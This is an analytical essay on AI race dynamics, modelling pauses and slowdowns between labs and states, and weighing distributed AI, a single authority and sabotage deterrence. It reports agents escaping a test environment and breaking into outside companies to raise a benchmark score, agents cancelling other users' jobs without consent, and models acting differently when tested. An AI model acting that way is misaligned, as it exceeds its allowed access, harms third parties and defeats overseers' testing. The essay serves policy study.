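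The effect of falling behind is also hard to measure in these races. When GPT-5-nano was given no description of its executive, it played Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading or tied for the lead. With a risk-loving executive, the order reversed, to 50 per cent when last and 63 per cent when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect this is mainly because Unsafe moves are faster, so players who make many of them are more likely to be in front, and has little to do with how leaders feel about risk. The same problem affects the human data.

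### The calls for a slower pace

*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes how the mood among companies racing to develop AI changed in 2026 as several events alarmed them. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, it became the first leading developer to call for a way to coordinate a global pause. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had been trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

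A week later, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that soon had more than 1,200 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

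The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and did not promise to do so themselves. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

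Congressman Gottheimer backed the petition and called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). In September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called the agents' recent behaviour a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the employees had, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, equally out of control, could do catastrophic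 damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now expected an extra year or two of safety research to reduce the risk greatly. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
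2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its rivals. That step makes a slower pace easier to verify but doesn't slow anything by itself. Anthropic left the limits on speed to the steps that require other companies or governments to join, as one would expect from the models of a race.

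According to Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI all agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, posted "Dario is right", and that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing down. OpenAI had already delayed its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards.

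### The White House Accord

The US government did not want a slowdown. In September, President Trump wrote on social media, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*). On 29 September, he announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of the largest American AI companies.

Under the accord, companies are to maintain internal controls, audit themselves, admit outside auditors and have their boards supervise safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making these commitments legally binding. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) added that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and supported building data centres quickly. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry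 accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The outside audits resemble Amodei's first step, although an auditor who visits occasionally would see less than an evaluator who works inside the company. The accord has no equivalent of his second step because it doesn't limit speed.

Trump also rejected joint safety work with China, which the third step would require. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China called the American campaign a "Cold War tactic". Each government therefore has a reason to doubt that the other would slow down, and American companies can cite China to explain why they can't slow down either.

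### What developers say about a careless rival

Some developers have safety policies that account for careless rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would publicly announce its decision to relax the requirements. It would also check that doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

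Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to create a serious risk by going ahead without adequate ones, since Anthropic would then add little to the total danger. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the risk openly and press the US government to act. In February 2026, it replaced this policy with one that no longer committed it to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell short. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Companies revise these documents often, so the wording in force at the end of 2026 may differ.

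A company with such a clause behaves somewhat like the copying players in the experiment. The clause is easy to defend when a rival's system has already created most of the danger, because the company's own caution then prevents little harm. It is harder to defend when each company's systems add a separate danger. If one developer's agents have a 5 per cent chance of escaping and causing a disaster, a second developer that accepts an equal and independent risk raises the chance of at least one disaster to almost 10 per cent.

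The clauses could also spread one company's mistake to others. A developer might wrongly conclude that a rival had become careless and relax its own safeguards, which would give the rival grounds to relax too. OpenAI's promises to confirm the danger and to stay stricter than the rival would slow this decline, but they would not stop it if the least careful developer kept lowering its standards, because OpenAI could then lower its own and still be stricter.

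### A race that nobody likes, or rules that suit the leaders

The companies may be stuck in a race they dislike. Axios calls their position a classic prisoner's dilemma, and Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the companies see it that way too. Martin says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. That sounds more like an assurance game, because in a prisoner's dilemma each company would keep racing even if it were sure the other would slow down.

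If the companies are in an assurance game, Amodei's plan might need little more than evaluators who can confirm that every company is holding back. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, each company will also have to face a penalty for racing. Schulman's wish for common knowledge and the employees' request for tools instead of orders make most sense if the signatories believe they are in an assurance game.

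A company's statements alone are weak evidence of what it wants, because a bluffer could make the same ones, as with Russia's warning in 1914. Actions that set the company back are stronger evidence. OpenAI paused training after the July breach and delayed Astra, and Martin notes that Altman said safety concerns would postpone the company's public share sale. These steps slowed OpenAI and probably cost it money. But OpenAI had just lost control of its agents, so it also had selfish reasons to fix its systems before selling more of them, whatever its rivals did.

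The less flattering reading is that the leading companies are seeking regulatory capture, meaning they want to shape regulation to protect their own position. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) listed this among the criticisms of the employees' statement, along with virtue signalling and naivety about China. Critics also asked why an industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The newsletter said all these criticisms had merit. Amodei acknowledges people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture before.

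The suspicion has some basis. Altman said OpenAI helped shape the wording of the employees' statement. Amodei wants governments to require other leading developers to match the access for evaluators that Anthropic has already chosen to give, and he presents pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead. Safety rules can also burden smaller companies more. A $10 million audit would take 0.1 per cent of the annual revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, and 10 per cent for one that earns $100 million.

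The auditors' independence is also in doubt. Mills describes distrust of some evaluators because they have close ties to the industry and share funders with it. If the companies largely choose who inspects them, outside audits could reassure the public without restraining the companies. They would also do little to reassure rivals, which is the main purpose of audits if the companies are in an assurance game.

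Regulatory capture doesn't explain everything. More than a thousand people at competing companies signed the statement, and some of them described the danger in terms unlikely to serve as marketing. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. AI stocks fell after Amodei's essay, so investors apparently didn't expect a slowdown to be good for the industry. The fall is weaker evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI themselves, because neither had yet sold shares to the public, and a rule could hurt their suppliers while protecting them from competitors.

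Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now runs the AI Futures Project, rejects both excuses for continuing. He told Mills that the top companies should avoid using their vast computing power to improve their models, and that employees who help to scale them up "are doing something wrong". He also described companies full of conflicted people who keep asking themselves whether they should stop. The usual answer is that a company that stopped alone would achieve little, and in Gan's model the other developers do keep going at a dangerous speed. This answer is least convincing from the leader, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm that is ahead can make the frontier safer by slowing down.

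Money makes it harder to tell what the companies want. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the industry will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years, which developers can recover only by outpacing their competitors. Executives may sincerely want everyone to slow down but be unable to persuade their investors to let them go first. They may also want a slowdown that keeps them ahead. These could both be true, and signing the accord doesn't show which motives a company had. Companies that only pretended to want a limit on the pace of development lost nothing by signing, and even those that wanted one could not get it from a government that opposed it.

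A proposal for a specific limit would reveal more about the leader's motives. Suppose the leader's capability is 100 on some scale and its closest rival's is 80. If a rule lets each improve by at most 10 points a year, the leader stays 20 points ahead. If the rule instead forbids anyone to go beyond 110 until safety research has caught up, the leader soon reaches the ceiling and the rival catches up. Both rules slow the frontier, but only the first protects the leader's position. Amodei's essay refers to limits on the rate of progress, which is closer to the first rule. A leader that also accepted a ceiling would give its rivals a better reason to believe that it cared more about the danger than about staying ahead.

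## How a race to build AI differs from a race between those who hold it

A company that falls behind in AI may lose customers and investors. A government also has to worry about what a rival state could do to it once the technology works. These fears belong to two races that work differently, one to build AI and one between those who hold it, though people often speak of a single AI race.

| | Race to build AI | Race between those who hold it |
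|---|---|---|
| Who competes | A few AI developers | Any AI-empowered actor, including those that only license AI |
| The prize | Profit, prestige and first use of the best systems | Power over rivals, or safety from them |
| Who suffers if things go wrong | Everyone, including the winner | Mainly losers and bystanders, unless war ruins the winner too |
| How many can enter | Few, while training needs vast data centres | Many, though few could win |
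| What rivals can observe | Released models, test scores, data centres | Some capabilities, but not plans or hidden weapons |
| Whether it ends | In many models, when somebody builds the target system | Only if one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage or all accept limits they can't escape |
| What would stop it | A safe pace that each can see the others keeping | Reliable limits on what the strong can do to the weak |

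The difference in numbers may not last. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards AGI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these projects could train a leading model today, but Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let many more actors build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

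Developers are also easier to watch than a state with a new weapon, which may gain most by keeping the weapon secret. Developers have to sell their models to earn money, so rivals can buy access and test them, even if the best models stay private for months.

The model of Roussel and colleagues ends when one state builds superintelligence, although they acknowledge that the loser might go on to build its own. Ending there simplifies a race between developers, but it leaves out all of a race between holders, which only starts at that point. *Against racing to AGI* lists five ways in which AI could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm. A disobedient AI could take over, somebody could use an obedient one to rule the world, or a rival could start a preventive war. A series of shocks could break society down, or people could gradually hand power to AI systems. Making AI obedient removes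 only the first of these dangers, and the others could arise long after the race to build AI was over.

### What changes when the AI obeys

If AI reliably obeys its owner, developers lose their selfish reason to be careful, and the harm from a race falls mainly on whoever loses it.

The following exercise uses the formulas of Roussel and colleagues to show how much depends on this, though they do not report the result themselves. As before, two evenly matched states race or pause, with victory worth 1 and defeat worth 0. Racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. In the first two rows of the table, a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. If that happens, neither state gets the prize, and both also suffer the loss given in the row.

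| | Both pause | Both race | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing control costs 5 | 0.50 | −0.33 | 0.08 | −0.43 |
| Losing control costs 0 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| AI always obeys | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The first row is an assurance game, so a joint pause can last. The second is a prisoner's dilemma, where a joint pause brings only the small benefit of avoiding the 15 per cent chance that the AI fails and nobody gets the prize. The last row lacks even that benefit, because the two results always add up to 1. One state can gain only what the other loses, so they have no shared interest in pausing.

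Narrowing the gap in value between victory and defeat does less to discourage racing when AI is obedient. In the second row, a joint pause becomes possible again if defeat is worth at least 0.61 instead of 0. In the last row, actors do better by racing whenever victory is worth more than defeat.

The exercise applies a model of building superintelligence to states that already have powerful AI, so racing has to be redefined as arming with AI as fast as possible, and winning as gaining power over the other state. The model includes only two states, which choose once, and it ignores the money that an arms race wastes. Repeated dealings could make restraint easier, while Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make it harder. The exercise therefore shows that AI's obedience removes one reason for restraint, but not how likely the holders of obedient AI are to fight.

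### What gives the holders a reason for restraint

Even if AI always obeys, the risk of war could give states a reason to pause. Suppose a race by either state carries a 15 per cent chance of a war that harms both, whoever wins. Before counting this harm, racing against a rival that pauses is worth about 0.32 times as much to a state as victory. A joint pause can therefore last if war would be at least 2.1 times as bad for each state as victory would be good. A nuclear war would surely be that bad. A quick cyberattack that wrecked the loser's networks and left the winner's intact would not be that bad, at least for the winner.

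Weapons that spread can also harm the state that makes them. A pathogen released abroad can spread back to the state that released it, and spies can copy a cyberweapon and use it against the state that built it. Drone factories don't spread, so powerful rivals should find it easier to agree on limits for pathogens than for drones.

Retaliation can restrain a state more reliably than shared damage, because a state can avoid retaliation by pausing. If a state expected to lose more than 0.32 to retaliation whenever it raced, it would do better to pause whatever its rival did. But AI might weaken this threat. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a perfect missile defence possible. They also cite Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures.

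A state that doubts its AI will obey has the same reason to be careful as the developers had. If it thinks there is a one in ten chance that its AI is not truly under control, and that such an AI would carry the original 15 per cent risk, then its chance of losing control after winning a race is 1.5 per cent. A joint pause can last if losing control would be at least 25 times as bad as victory would be good, as a government that took human extinction seriously might well believe.

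Such doubt is reasonable. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. But they warn that apparent success could make governments complacent, as decades without a nuclear war have done. A state that wrongly trusted its AI would no longer be restrained by doubt, though the danger would remain.

### How each race feeds the other

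Fear of what a rival would do with powerful AI is one of the main reasons people give for building it faster. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told President Trump that America must win the "AI War". It ran the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The investor Marc Andreessen, opposing safety regulation, called Chinese global domination the greatest single risk of AI. The Washington Examiner's *America's AI race against China gets a boost* repeats the claim that the winner will have the strongest military and economy. Transformer points out that the companies promoting the idea of a race benefit from it, but they may believe it too.

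The same model can show how this fear affects developers. Roussel and colleagues never value defeat below 0. The next table extends their formula to defeats that a state would value below 0, such as conquest, so its figures are also illustrative. The table again uses a 15 per cent chance of losing control.

| Value of defeat (victory = 1) | Lowest cost of losing control at which two equal states can both pause |
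|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 |
| −1 | 4.2 |
| −5 | 14.5 |

The more a state fears its rival's victory, the more danger from its own AI it will accept to prevent it. Wang himself warned of this, with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, soon after his advertisement appeared. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, the three recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might similarly tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

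The race to build AI determines how unequal its holders will be. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put American models six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. He thought the lead would be closer to 18 months if Chinese developers could not train their models on the answers of American ones. If effective training compute grows tenfold a year, a lead of six to nine months means about 3 to 6 times as much effective compute, and a lead of 18 months about 32 times as much. A dispute between companies over such copying could therefore greatly affect the balance of power between states.

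Competition also affects who holds AI and what kind they hold. Rendall and colleagues expect states that put power first to gain influence at the expense of states that don't. *Against racing to AGI* adds that a state facing a powerful adversary has an incentive to train its AI to seek power. Such an AI might be harder to control, so rivalry between holders of obedient AI could bring back the risk that it stops obeying them.

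### The case for keeping a national lead

Supporters of an American lead in AI argue that it protects people both from AI that no one controls and from AI that obeys people who would misuse it. Amodei fears that Chinese projects would take safety risks that American companies try to avoid. He also fears that if those projects avoided disaster, they could use AI-driven drones and other weapons to dominate democracies.

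A lead could also allow time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that the United States should give up part of its lead to do more of this work when progress was fastest. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. In May 2026, Anthropic argued for securing a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it thought would also help safety talks with China.

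Safety rules might reduce this lead only slightly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the rules safety advocates want would set the United States back by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, compared with its tenfold advantage in computing power. If that means 2 per cent more time, a two-year project would finish about two weeks late. On this view, chips matter much more than safety rules. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up.

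### The case against

Amodei hopes that slowing down would give American companies an extra year or two for safety research, but their lead over Chinese projects may be too short to allow it. He thinks they can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, since otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them, and Chhabra, who works at his company, puts the lead at six to nine months.

Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that even two years would fall far short, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which no likely lead could provide. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the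 United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei had rejected a pause the day before, calling it infeasible and undesirable.

A longer lead would give the United States more time for safety work, but it would also frighten China more. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 warning that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI work before it was too late. An American promise to spend 18 months on safety would not reassure them, because the United States could spend that time on weapons instead (the commitment problem).

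Aschenbrenner's plan therefore needs a lot of luck. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then intimidate China or disarm it without unacceptable losses. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power at home.

Beijing has already objected to one such plan. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that Amodei's essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the plan would slow both countries down while keeping China behind.

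Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it needs to lead in. One country might have the best model while the other has more factories and robots that use AI. A lead is dangerous when it lets one side do something the other can't stop, such as launch a cyberattack on weapons and infrastructure that the victim can't detect or recover from.

He also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape control while assuming that China's AI would obey. This criticism largely doesn't apply to Amodei, who fears a Chinese lead whether or not China's AI obeys. But the two dangers call for different policies. Helping Chinese developers control their AI benefits the United States if that AI might otherwise escape, but could give China a more reliable weapon if the AI would already obey.

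China may not be racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of such a race in Chinese public statements or behaviour, and fear that American talk of a race could start one. But Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

In September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quoted him and argued that it would be foolish not to test his claim in talks. If China would pause once it trusted the United States to do the same, believing Bessent's prediction could keep both countries racing unnecessarily.

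The case for a lead is strongest when the lead is modest and the leader uses it for safety work that others can check. It is weakest when the lead is several years, which might be long enough to make AI safe but would also give the leader's rivals the most to fear.

### Which evidence applies to both races

Doubts about whether AI can bring a decisive advantage apply to developers and holders alike. *Against racing to AGI* starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which a state's payoff is 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. The dangers of a race lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, but racing is still the better choice whether or not the rival races. Doubts about a decisive advantage then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, so a state gains nothing by racing against a restrained rival. This step doesn't depend on losing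 control of AI, so it applies equally to obedient systems. But if there is any chance that the rival will race, racing still does slightly better, because a state gets 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. The case against racing therefore also needs the paper's claim that a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

The argument that public fear could slow a race to build AI is harder to apply to a race between those who hold it. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable, and they treat growing concern as a sign that a pause is becoming more realistic. That makes sense if voters fear their own country's AI. Voters who mainly fear a rival's AI may want their government to go faster, so knowing only how worried people are would not be enough to predict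 which policy they would support.

Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory race has a similar limit. People's habit of copying a rival might appear whether they are racing to build AI or already hold it, but winners in the experiment gained no power over losers, so it can't show how people would behave if losing meant being dominated.

States may also have less reason to share safety methods once they hold AI than while they are racing to build it. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues take this as a model for sharing ways to control AI, since no state gains if a rival loses control. The nuclear locks made accidents less likely without making Soviet missiles more powerful. A method that makes AI follow orders reliably could prevent accidents but also make a rival's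 AI more powerful, so a state might withhold it once it feared what the rival would order its AI to do more than it feared an accident.

Recent talks between the US and Chinese governments have made more progress on how they use AI than on how fast they build it. In September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. After the leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) noted that the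 two countries were still competing for supremacy in AI. They may have been able to agree on this rule because both have an interest in preventing a war that machines start by mistake. The rule doesn't limit how fast either country builds AI or what its leaders may order the AI to do.

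## What arrangements could protect unequal actors

A rule that keeps humans involved in military decisions gives little protection against attacks that humans order deliberately, and the small country in the opening case has more to fear from such orders by a stronger actor than from machines that fire by mistake. Four kinds of arrangement might protect it: spreading powerful AI widely, placing it under one authority, letting rivals threaten each other's AI projects, and making agreements that rivals can check. A selfish actor in the lead will accept one of these only if it expects to do worse by refusing, which depends on the size of its lead.

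### Giving everyone powerful AI

Supporters of wide distribution want to stop any single actor from getting far ahead. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that protect people without giving them much power to attack, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. The book *Gaming the Future*, by Allison Duettmann, Christine Peterson and Mark Miller, proposes a world with many centres of power that cooperate voluntarily, with help from cryptography and secure computers. If these plans worked, nobody would be strong enough to dominate the others, so actors would no longer have to fear it. Actors who could defend themselves would also have less reason to strike first.

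But some technologies could let one user harm everyone. James Fearon, whose theory of bargaining appeared earlier, discusses this danger in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He thinks it is obvious that if anyone on Earth could make and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try.

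Suppose one person in 100 million, or about 80 people worldwide, would try to release a dangerous pathogen. If defences had a 95 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, they would have less than a 2 per cent chance of stopping all 80. To keep the chance of even one successful release below 10 per cent, they would have to stop about 99.9 per cent of attempts. Fearon is slightly less worried about states, which can deter each other and have to keep their own people from getting sick. Sharing AI among twenty governments might therefore be much safer than sharing it among billions of people.

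Seth Herd takes the objection further in a 2026 forum post, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He argues that because defences are unlikely to cover every weapon AI might invent, somebody would have to monitor every computer and workshop that could produce one, and would thereby gain the concentrated power that distributing AI was supposed to prevent. Herd accepts that encryption and publicly checkable AIs might let many parties share the monitoring without any of them being able to abuse it. He also thinks sharing today's open models probably makes the world safer, but he objects to spreading AI that can invent new weapons or build much smarter AI.

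A selfish leader would accept only part of this arrangement. An AI company earns money by selling access to its models, so it will offer that access widely, but it gains by keeping its best model to itself and controlling the computers that run the others. A small country that only rents its AI could lose access in a dispute, so it needs its own copy of a strong model and enough chips to run it. The leader might want weaker actors to have these if it expected to lose its lead and feared whoever came next, but not if it expected to keep its lead.

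### When each person has a separate agent

Distributing AI can also cause problems among people who wish each other no harm. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested up to five AI models in 77 scenarios, usually running each one 20 times. In each scenario, several users made different requests that depended on the same limited resource. They compared a single agent serving all the users with a team in which each user had a separate agent, and tested the teams with and without messaging between agents.

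The scenarios came from four simulated settings. Researchers shared an overnight budget for AI use, programmers tried to get fixes through a queue before a deadline, urgent patients sought appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups shared a meal order or travel booking. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings.

| Setting and measure of success | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that can message each other |
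|---|---|---|
| AI budget: value of work finished, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programming queue: value of fixes accepted, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user in each scenario had a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

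Many of the failures came from inaction or haste. When the number of agents sharing the AI budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5's agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the group orders, agents often checked out before receiving a message about the special request. Letting agents send messages raised Claude Opus 5's score with the AI budget from 7 to 30 per cent, but at the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, its teams did better without messages.

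GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5's agents never did. (Another AI model judged whether there was consent, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.) Runs with this interference usually completed more valuable work than runs of the same scenario without it. A group's total output can therefore rise while some members lose control of their own affairs.

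The experiment supports coordination more than it supports a single authority. Paliskara and colleagues gave some Claude teams an extra agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others. This improved the use of the AI budget at every team size, even when the extra agent could only give advice. When the extra agent was also told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. At the clinic, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients raised the success rate of Claude Opus 5's teams to 95.3 per cent. Separate agents can therefore do as well as a single one while keeping their power to act, at least in small groups.

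But somebody has to provide the adviser or write the instructions, and the researchers warn that this may not happen in systems that develop on their own. The users in these scenarios were also roughly equal, and none could use what they won to overpower the others. So the results show how separate agents might waste resources, but not whether they would end up in a struggle for domination.

### Putting AI under one authority

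A single authority would have no rivals to fear, so it would have no reason to strike first. It could also stop dangerous AI from spreading. Herd thinks a single authority might be the least bad practical option, though he would prefer to slow down or pause AI development if that were possible.

Herd's case rests on psychology. He blames much of the cruelty of past rulers on insecurity, bad information and their need for other people's labour or land. Many kings could expect torture or death if they lost power. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev believed a regional party chief who promised to triple meat production, and the region then slaughtered so many animals that it crippled its later output. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be safe, could get honest advice and could make everybody rich while giving up almost nothing. Herd expects most people in that position to become kinder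 over decades or centuries. He puts the chance of a very bad outcome under the people most likely to gain such control at 1 to 10 per cent, but says he is very uncertain.

One commenter replied that Herd's examples show powerful people hurting others whenever they could gain even slightly from it, which is what people ordinarily mean by evil. Herd answered that profit would no longer matter to someone whose AI could produce almost anything. This answers the worry about greed, but a ruler might also want to be worshipped or to impose their beliefs on everyone, and Herd himself lists similar dangers. No ruler has had the security he describes, so there is little evidence about how it would affect anyone.

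The earlier example with five actors somewhat supports his estimate. If each has a 1 per cent chance per year of ordering an attack, the chance that at least one has done so passes 10 per cent in the third year. One ruler might look safer than five rivals given that risk, but an attack can fail and the survivors of a war can rebuild, whereas a cruel ruler with obedient superintelligence might stay in power indefinitely. Even a kind ruler would have a master's power over everyone, as a Roman slave owner did over slaves he mostly left alone.

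The prospect of a single authority also makes the race to become it more desperate, because an actor that expects to live under its rival's rule forever if it loses will take great risks to win. Herd accepts that competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse. A struggle for permanent control of the world could therefore produce a worse ruler than his estimate assumes.

A leader would accept this arrangement if it expected to be in charge, but its rivals would want a share of the control. Herd thinks a small, cooperative group would be safer than one person, because the members would have to balance their wishes. The United States and China might form such a group to keep dangerous AI from everyone else. Fearon notes that Washington and Moscow came to see a common interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The two countries would still restrain each other, but people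 elsewhere would be under the control of two powers instead of one.

### Threatening a rival's AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) assumes that strong states will not let a rival gain dominance through AI. It proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states threaten to disable any AI project that looks like an attempt to do so. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, explains how this might work. States would begin with limited sabotage and escalate if the rival carried on. The main trigger would be a huge fleet of AIs designing their own successors without human help. States would keep their data centres vulnerable enough for rivals to disrupt, and would open their projects to some inspection.

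If everyone believed the threat, a sprint for dominance would be unlikely to succeed, and states that had fallen behind would have a less destructive option than war. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the means to carry it out already exist. Rivals could attack data centres, which give off too much heat to hide easily underground, or interrupt the supply of chips.

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is much less clear than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, so it may never be obvious which step justifies an attack. A state might also hide its project or spread it over many sites. Sabotage could fail, or it could start a war. The United States indicated in 2018 that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

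Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without an exact threshold. Nobody knows how much damage to the American power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. They add that the threat of sabotage can deter a project even if its owner would never learn who carried it out.

Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with their critics about how much time rivals would have. They say most projections put self-improving AI months to years from reaching superintelligence, while David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that it might take only days or weeks. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, a threat to interrupt a rival's AI development can work only if outsiders can detect a stage of progress at which interruption would prevent AI from becoming smarter than people. The threat is useless if the first visible warning comes after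 that stage.

Even a credible threat of sabotage may not deter a state from continuing its AI project. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having a rival wreck it. Suppose that, compared with stopping, success would leave the leading state 10 units better off and sabotage would leave it 1 unit worse off. It would then continue unless it put the chance of sabotage above about 91 per cent.

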